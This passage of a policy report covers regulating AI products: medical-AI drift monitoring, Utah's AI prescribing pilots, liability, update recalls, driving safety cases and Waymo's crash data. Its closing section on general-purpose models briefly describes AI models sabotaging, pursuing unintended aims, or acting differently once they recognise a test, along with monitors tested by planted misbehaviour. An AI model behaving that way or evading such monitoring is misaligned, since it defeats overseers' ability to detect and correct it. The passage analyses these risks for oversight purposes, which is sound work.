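| 30 | 87 cases (9 weeks) | 350 cases (35 weeks) |
| 40 | 130 cases (13 weeks) | 800 cases (1.5 years) |
| 60 | 224 cases (22 weeks) | 3,300 cases (6.4 years) |

At level 40, the manufacturer would notice the decline after about three months and investigate a false alarm every year and a half. If the program screens ten times as many people as the specialists examine, it would miss about 65 extra cases in those three months. A much larger fall, to 70%, would trigger the same alarm in about three weeks.

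The chart is far less useful for local problems. If the ten weekly cases come from 20 clinics and only one clinic has the new camera, that clinic contributes one case every two weeks, and its own chart would need about five years to detect the problem. The manufacturer could pay for ten cases a week at every clinic, but with 20 charts it would get a false alarm about every four weeks. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. The problem is worse for continuously learning models, because each unit needs its own chart.

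A monitoring plan would be much more informative if it stated the size of decline it is meant to detect, the expected delay in detecting it, and the expected rate of false alarms.

### When doctors act on the prediction

Some programs predict an event that doctors can then prevent. This changes the outcomes that the manufacturer uses to judge the program.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients would deteriorate without treatment. A program flags 90 of them and 90 patients who would have stayed well. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents 60% of the deteriorations.

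| | Would deteriorate without treatment | Deteriorate in the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 78% |

The program still has a sensitivity of 90%, but the estimate from the records is 78%. The share of its warnings that seem correct falls from 50% to 20%. More effective treatment makes the program look worse, and a cumulative sum chart based on these records would soon raise an alarm. If the manufacturer retrained the model on the same records, the model could learn to classify these patients as low risk, and staff might stop treating them.

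The bias can also inflate measured sensitivity. If doctors trust a negative result and order no further tests, nobody finds the missed cases.

Hospitals could randomly hide some warnings and compare outcomes. This would give the clearest answer, but it is hard to justify when the treatment is known to help. They can more easily record which patients were treated and when, then estimate what would have happened without treatment. That estimate depends on recording everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. For a purely diagnostic program, specialists can make the reference diagnosis without seeing the program's answer, which avoids most of the problem.

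### Declines, incident reports and recalls

Researchers documented drift before the current generation of AI. Davis, Lasko and colleagues built several models of kidney injury risk on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals and applied them to the next nine years of admissions. They reported in 2017 that the models still ranked patients well by risk but increasingly overestimated it.

Epic's sepsis model is a well-known example of a deployed product performing worse than its developer had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the developer's 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. These results come from separate evaluations, so they don't show that the model's performance declined over time, but hospitals had been relying on the developer's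 higher figures.

Incident reports contain little about drift. A decline in accuracy is easy to overlook in incident reporting because each missed patient looks like an ordinary error by a device known to be imperfect. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports to FDA about devices with machine learning, from 2015 to October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the reports, and 16% of the reports described actual harm. Problems with how people used the devices accounted for only 7% of reports but were four times as likely to involve harm.

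According to MedTech Dive's summary, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, of which 60 (6%) had a total of 182 recall events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study concludes that recalls were uncommon, happened early and mainly involved products without clinical validation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

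AI devices with missing clinical evidence may be recalled more often, but the link is not firmly established. Among 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024, manufacturers recalled 43 (4.8%), after a median of 458 days, which may be short partly because most of the devices were new. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies, but the data were compatible with values from 0.84 to 3.52. Recall counts are also an imperfect measure of safety, because manufacturers that monitor carefully will find more reasons to recall.

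In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in actual use. The request followed up a discussion at the agency's advisory committee meeting in November 2024. Topics included performance measures, sources of data, and what should trigger a response (*FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, In Compliance Magazine). Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The request created no new duty, so US manufacturers cannot use it as a standard for how much monitoring is enough.

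### Utah's prescribing pilot

Supervision can also start strict and loosen as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how physicians check the results:

| Stage | Check by physicians | Error rate excluded if every case is clean |
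|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Above 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly | Above 0.6% |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Depends on the number reviewed |

The last column uses the 3/*n* rule for a run without failures, at 95% confidence.

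The company may move to the next stage only with 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Agreement in 95 of the first 100 cases would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. If 500 patients had no serious adverse events, that would be compatible with a true rate of up to six per 1,000. The true rate is probably far lower for mild acne and topical treatments, but the pilot's early stages could not show that. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical advisor said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

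In the final stage, rare errors could take months to detect. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous. A 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of the two, so physicians would need about five months on average to find one from the sample alone. Physicians must also review every side effect, which should help them catch some errors sooner if patients report the side effects.

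An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets AI renew existing prescriptions. According to Mondaq, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then about 10% of later ones. If physicians find no errors in those 250, the state can rule out an error rate above 1.2% for that class. Utah's Medical Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies can propose their own benchmarks, but the AI office and the licensing agency have to approve them.

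The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla Health twelve months of relief from certain state rules and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. Federal law still applies. The company may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

### Liability as a backstop

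Liability gives manufacturers a reason to fix problems that authorities never notice. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU law on defective products, covers products that manufacturers place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive expressly includes software. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective.

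Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. It could have used this defence for a robot that learned something dangerous a year later. The new Directive removes the defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as this is within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A manufacturer that knew about the new camera and never adapted the screening program could therefore be liable for the decline.

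Still, small declines are hard to litigate. At 90% sensitivity the program misses 10 of every 100 patients with the disease, and at 85% it misses 15. If the extra five cannot be distinguished from the other ten, the chance that the decline caused any given miss is only one in three, which most courts would not find sufficient proof. The chance passes one half only when sensitivity falls below 80%, where the number of misses has more than doubled. The monitoring rules therefore matter most for smaller declines.

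The General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, covers consumer products where no sector law deals with the risk. It lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the aspects to consider when assessing safety. It sets no test for them, so manufacturers must decide what evidence to collect.

In the US, state law governs most liability claims. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many of these claims when the device has premarket approval. But most AI devices reached the market through 510(k), which gives manufacturers much less of this protection.

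### When the version at fault no longer exists

An investigator who wants to know why a robot hit someone needs the model as it was at that moment. This is usually easy for a frozen model, because the manufacturer can archive each version and the robot's log shows which one was running. But a continuously learning model may have changed its parameters by the next day.

Article 73 of the AI Act addresses part of this problem. During an investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But this rule does not cover a robot that keeps learning outside an investigation, so the manufacturer would have to stop the learning or save a copy of the system as soon as it hears of the accident.

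Saving regular copies of the model would be safer. If 1,000 robots each save a 100-megabyte model once a day, they produce about 37 terabytes a year, which a company can store quite cheaply. Camera images take more space and raise privacy questions, but without them an investigator would have to guess what the robot saw in order to rerun the saved model.

Legal record-keeping periods may be too short for later liability claims. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for one year and the log of software versions for five, but a person can generally bring a claim under the new liability Directive for up to ten years after the sale. If a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence it still has, the court must presume that the product was defective, but it is unclear whether this rule helps when the manufacturer lawfully deleted the evidence years earlier. The court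 must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but only once the injured person has shown that the defect or link is likely.

### Recall by software update

A manufacturer can now recall a product without bringing it back to a workshop. Under US medical device rules, a correction made at the customer's site counts as a recall, and a software update can be such a correction. A manufacturer can update a connected fleet of vehicles within days, far faster than it could replace their brakes.

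It is harder to know whether the update worked. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to add warnings and checks to its driver-assistance system, mostly over the air. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, after cars that had received it crashed.

For a learned component, the remedy is often a retrained model, which needs its own tests. In the eye-screening example, the manufacturer would need hundreds of patients with the disease to show that the new version had restored sensitivity, and the faulty version would stay in use while the manufacturer looked for them. The manufacturer could restrict how the product is used in the meantime. Clinics could go back to the old camera or refer every patient to a specialist, and a warehouse could limit its robots to a speed at which they would not seriously hurt a person they failed to detect.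 These measures cost customers money, so manufacturers may be tempted to release the update before testing is finished.

Updates can also destroy evidence. If the recall overwrites the faulty model on every robot and the manufacturer has kept no copy, nobody can later test what that model would have missed. An authority that orders a correction should also require the manufacturer to keep a copy of the old version.

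## Safety cases and management rules where no threshold can be written

A regulator can easily say that an automated car should be at least as safe as a good driver, but testing for that is much harder. Serious crashes are so rare that a test fleet cannot drive far enough before sale, as the 275-million-mile calculation showed. Dangerous situations also vary too much for a few track tests to represent them. Regulators have therefore begun to ask manufacturers for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. They combine it with rules on how the manufacturer manages risk.

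### A careful and competent driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, while the driver does something else. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Assessors can judge what is preventable by asking what a competent and careful human driver could have avoided.

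The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same benchmark. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

The careful driver described in Regulation No. 157 is better than average. Crash statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and nobody publishes a separate crash rate for careful drivers. The regulation therefore includes two mathematical models of the careful driver as guidance.

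One situation they cover is a cut-in, in which a slower car moves across from the next lane, close in front of the automated one. The simpler model, which Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman describe in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), is based on reaction time:

- The driver starts to notice the cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
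- The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- If the cars are then less than two seconds from colliding, the driver brakes, reaching a deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 108 km/h and the other car at 72 km/h, so the gap closes by 10 metres every second. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes, and by another 9.5 metres before the speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when the other car starts to leave its lane. A crash counts as preventable if the gap is 25 metres, but not if it is 15 metres.

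A computer that started braking after half a second would need only about 14.5 metres. The model driver sets only a minimum, because the Regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US study in which volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. They replaced the real driver's braking in each recording with the model's. The reaction-time model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the danger it predicts. It braked much earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

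The comparison is somewhat biased against the reaction-time model, because the sample contains only near-crashes, in which the real driver avoided crashing. Drivers who reacted as late as the model may have crashed and so been left out. Still, the two models are supposed to represent the same driver, and a manufacturer that relies on the slower one can treat more crashes as unpreventable.

### The UN rules of 2026

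On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules are set out in two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the US, China and Canada can write into their own law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

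Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force on 6 December 2026, so no authority could grant an approval under it. After the vote in June, the United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The Regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The Regulation covers systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. As Inside Global Tech explains, the manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, and it does so in four ways:

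- It writes a safety case, which the approval authority reviews.
- It runs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, training staff and checking changes. The authority audits these procedures.
- It tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. The authority checks whether the chosen scenarios cover what the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.
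- After sale, it monitors the vehicles and reports significant safety events.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. The Regulation thus combines a performance-based requirement that nobody can test directly with management-based requirements that an auditor can check.

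Guidance on the Regulation is due for adoption in March 2027. Under a July 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver would be a general concept, and each manufacturer would explain how it applies that concept. One manufacturer could simulate a driver with a 1.15-second reaction time, and another could compare its cars' behaviour with recorded traffic. This would allow better models than those in Regulation No. 157, but two authorities could accept quite different levels of safety.

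The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, do give a number, an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to support it. According to the preamble, automated driving systems are so complex that manufacturers' documentation and safety management have to supplement the tests.

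The US may find the UN template hard to adopt, because an official's judgment that a safety case is convincing would probably not count as an objective test under *Chrysler*. A country that cannot incorporate a global regulation must tell the forum why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA is collecting comments on voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. China has chosen more detailed rules, and its mandatory standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

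### A safety case and its next update

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi. Its main claim is that the taxi is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver in one city, at up to 50 km/h, except in snow. The company cannot test this directly, so it divides the claim into smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument connecting the two |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi avoids every cut-in crash that the benchmark driver would avoid | 20,000 simulated cut-ins and 200 on a test track | The simulations cover the range seen in the city's traffic, and the simulator predicts the track results accurately |
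| It detects other road users early enough | Results for 50,000 recorded encounters | The encounters resemble those in the city, and nobody used them for training |
| It stops safely if a part fails | Tests in which engineers disable each sensor and computer in turn | The engineers have thought of all the important faults |
| The company will notice and correct dangers it did not foresee | Monitoring plan and records of past corrections | The company will handle new dangers as well as it handled earlier ones |

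Most of the doubt concerns the last column. An assessor can easily confirm that 20,000 simulations were run, but will find it harder to tell whether they left out a kind of cut-in that occurs in the city, such as a cargo bike swerving round a parked van.

Now the company retrains the network that detects other road users. The results of the tests with disabled sensors may still hold. The company can reuse the 50,000 encounters, but it has to run the new network on them.

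The simulated cut-ins are easier to get wrong. Suppose the simulator skips the network and gives the taxi's planning software each car's position after 0.2 seconds, because the old network took that long. If the new network takes 0.5 seconds in heavy rain, the taxi needs three more metres when the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. The company could rerun all 20,000 simulations and still see a pass, because the simulator's delay would be set to 0.2 seconds. A useful safety case records such assumptions so that engineers can find the claims that depend on them.

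UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have a software update management system, which the approval authority audits. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension. An identification number links each approved system to its software versions, so inspectors can check which version a car has.

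This assessment is simple if the update changes only the seat heating. It is much harder for a retrained network, and a strict authority could demand an extension every time. The UN working group has listed "system updates and thresholds" for its next phase, with proposals due by January 2029. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands suggested that authorities instead regulate how a manufacturer develops, tests and changes its AI, which would avoid re-approval of model updates. This seems to place more trust in the firm than FDA's change control plans do, since those include an agreed test for each version.

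### Who challenges the argument

A company writes a safety case to show that its system is safe. In 2011 the engineer Nancy Leveson argued that this goal invites confirmation bias, because people look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want and overlook evidence against it. She recommended that engineers instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of flying. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported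 the result without properly checking the work.

Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them to be shorter, more useful to the people operating the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases". Defenders of safety cases add that a written argument at least exposes its assumptions to criticism. A pass mark on a short test also relies on assumptions, for example that mannequins resemble pedestrians, but nobody has to write them down. The company or the authority can pay a separate team to look for reasons each claim might be false. This should reduce confirmation bias, as long as the team doesn't depend on the project's success.

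A safety case helps less if the assessor lacks the skill or access to challenge the company. An authority that cannot run the simulator can check little more than whether the documents are complete. The UK has warned that approving a driving system separately from the car could lead suppliers to withhold information, although it would also avoid repeated assessments of the same system.

*End-to-end systems*, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, may make the problem worse. In an October 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan said that it is hard to understand such a system's decisions, reproduce them, or find the cause of an accident. The table's claim that the taxi detects other road users early enough would also be hard to test, because an end-to-end system may have no separate detector.

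Authorities could respond by running scenarios the manufacturer has not seen and by hiring specialists at the applicant's expense. They can also compare the safety case with what happens on the road.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports the results up to March 2026. The last two columns of this table follow from those figures by simple arithmetic:

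| Crash type | Reported difference | Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 94% fewer (45 crashes) | About 3 against 48 | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 82% fewer (306 crashes) | About 67 against 373 | 77–86% |
| Any injury | 82% fewer (707 crashes) | About 155 against 862 | 79–85% |

The intervals are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. They also show how much the serious-injury result depends on a few events. Three more such crashes would have lowered the 94% figure to about 87%.

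An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles compared 11 types of crash, regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with injuries at intersections and 92% fewer in which pedestrians were injured. The reduction therefore extends beyond minor bumps and any one easy kind of driving.

The benchmark estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. It relies on police records, adjusted for unreported injuries and for where Waymo drives. The legal benchmark of a careful and competent driver is stricter. To match Waymo's record, careful drivers would have to have serious-injury crashes at about a sixteenth of the average rate, or between a fifth and a sixth at the cautious end of the interval. Care alone may not reduce crashes that much, but nobody has measured how far it can reduce them.

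Waymo also chooses the methods and publishes the results, although outsiders can check its crashes against the reports it has to file with NHTSA.

The software changed during the count, so the overall result for the 220 million miles is an average across many versions, most of which are no longer in use. Waymo (2026) adds that the operating environment changed substantially, for example through the addition of airport trips.

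Looking only at the most recent miles partly addresses this. Waymo's page previously covered about 170 million miles to December 2025 and reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, or about 3 against 38 expected for human drivers. Subtracting these figures from the current ones leaves 50 million miles in which human drivers would have had about ten serious-injury crashes and Waymo apparently had none. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a rate below about 30% of the human one. For crashes with any injury, the same subtraction gives about 36 against 200, so the newer versions don't seem to be worse.

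The evidence on a single version is much weaker. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a version that lasts a month covers about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have had about four serious-injury crashes over that distance, and a month without any would only show that Waymo's rate was below about 80% of theirs. Evidence from a new city is also weak. Human drivers would have averaged 1.2 such crashes over Waymo's 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, with a 30% chance of having none.

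Near misses are more common than crashes, so they could reveal a bad update sooner. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. This result is promising, but recognising a crash in a recording is easier than predicting how many crashes a new version will cause.

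### When neither the result nor the design can be fixed

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue for management-based rules where the regulator can't measure the result and firms differ too much for one design to suit them all. In these cases neither a performance-based nor a prescriptive requirement works well, but a management-based rule can draw on what firms know about their own products. Food safety rules often work this way because inspectors can't test every meal and factories differ too much for a single set of hygiene procedures.

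In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that AI has too many forms and uses, and changes too quickly, for fixed limits, which they compare to guardrails along a road. They compare management-based rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person stays in control. Under such rules, firms could develop new systems as long as they kept watching for problems and responding to them.

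There is some evidence that such rules reduce harm. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Bennear compared factories in US states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals with factories elsewhere. Although factories generally did not have to carry out their plans, the requirement was associated with a fall of about 30% in reported releases. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because factories had by then made the cheap improvements. The effect of such rules is harder to isolate in food safety because, for example, the 1996 US rule for meat and poultry combined hazard plans with limits on *Salmonella*.

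California requires employers to have an injury prevention programme, and a RAND evaluation of this rule (Mendeloff and colleagues, 2012) bears on the worry that management-based rules reward paperwork. Inspectors usually checked only whether a written programme existed, and penalising employers who lacked one had no clear effect on injuries. In about 5% of inspections, they looked further and cited employers for failing to train workers, find hazards or investigate accidents. Injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since inspectors may look harder at workplaces after an unusually bad year. But the contrast suggests that management-based rules work when inspectors check what people do.

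The proposed guidance on UN Regulation No. 185 would be a slight step backward because it shifts attention from whether measures work to whether they exist. An earlier draft said that one requirement ensures "effective communication channels", but the July 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs refers only to the channels' existence. Similarly, guidance under which firms were expected to develop competence through training would instead focus on whether training plans exist. Under another proposed passage, staff in roles that affect safety should still be competent, which would give auditors some basis for looking beyond the plan, though an auditor with little time could easily stop there.

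### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, has no single intended purpose. It can write software, answer medical questions or run a company's computer systems, and developers release new versions every few months. Regulators can't easily specify the result they want from the model as a whole, let alone prescribe a design.

Existing law therefore relies mostly on management-based rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models and keep them secure, assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Neither law sets a maximum level of risk.

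Some developers also publish arguments that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take harmful actions of their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report states the risk in words because nobody has measured a rate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic argued its assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope. This is a little like a change control plan, except that no regulator had approved the scope.

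*Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* explains that Anthropic's 186-page report from August 2026 covers three threats. They are misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), AI that automates AI research, and AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons.

METR assessed the first part in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and training against misalignment. METR considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

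A safety argument based on limited capabilities may no longer hold for the next model. A warehouse robot may be safe because its motor is too weak to hurt anyone, but that argument fails once the manufacturer fits a stronger motor. The delay before a review is published makes this worse. Anthropic's report described its models as of 15 July 2026, but by the time METR published its review on 20 October, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

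The review also shows why assessors need access to unpublished evidence. Anthropic gave METR examples that it withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside review can also improve a developer's safety argument. METR (2026) issued an updated review of an earlier Anthropic report and expected the company to revise the public version accordingly. But developers still take part voluntarily, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

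Some narrower results are measurable, and a regulator could set thresholds for them today:

| Possible requirement | Can an assessor measure it today? |
|---|---|
| The model refuses a set of dangerous requests, including disguised ones | Yes, but users will invent disguises that the test lacks |
| It completes test tasks without using files or accounts it has been told to avoid | Yes, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use |
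| The developer's monitoring catches misbehaviour that assessors have planted | Yes, but real misbehaviour may be harder to spot |
| The developer can stop all copies it runs within a set time | Yes, by a drill, though not for copies that others have downloaded |
| The model is safe in every use people find for it | No, because nobody can list the uses or the correct answers |
| It has no harmful aims that tests fail to reveal | No, because good behaviour in tests is compatible with such aims |
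| The probability of a catastrophe is below a stated figure | No, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted way to calculate it |

Even the measurable results need strict thresholds because these models perform so many tasks. If a model completes 30,000 test tasks without a forbidden action, the 3/*n* rule supports a rate below one in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that would still allow up to 100 forbidden actions. For monitoring, assessors could plant 300 examples of misbehaviour. If the monitor caught all of them, the same rule would support a miss rate below 1% for examples of that kind.

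A regulator could also require a developer to state when its safety argument stops applying. If the developer argues that the risk is low because a model cannot carry out long attacks on computer networks unaided, it could name a test of that ability and a score above which the argument no longer holds. A new model that exceeded the score would need a different argument before release, such as one based on monitoring that assessors had tested by trying to evade it. The score would not measure the probability of a catastrophe, and it would work only if the model performed as well as it could on the test and the developer had identified the ability that matters.
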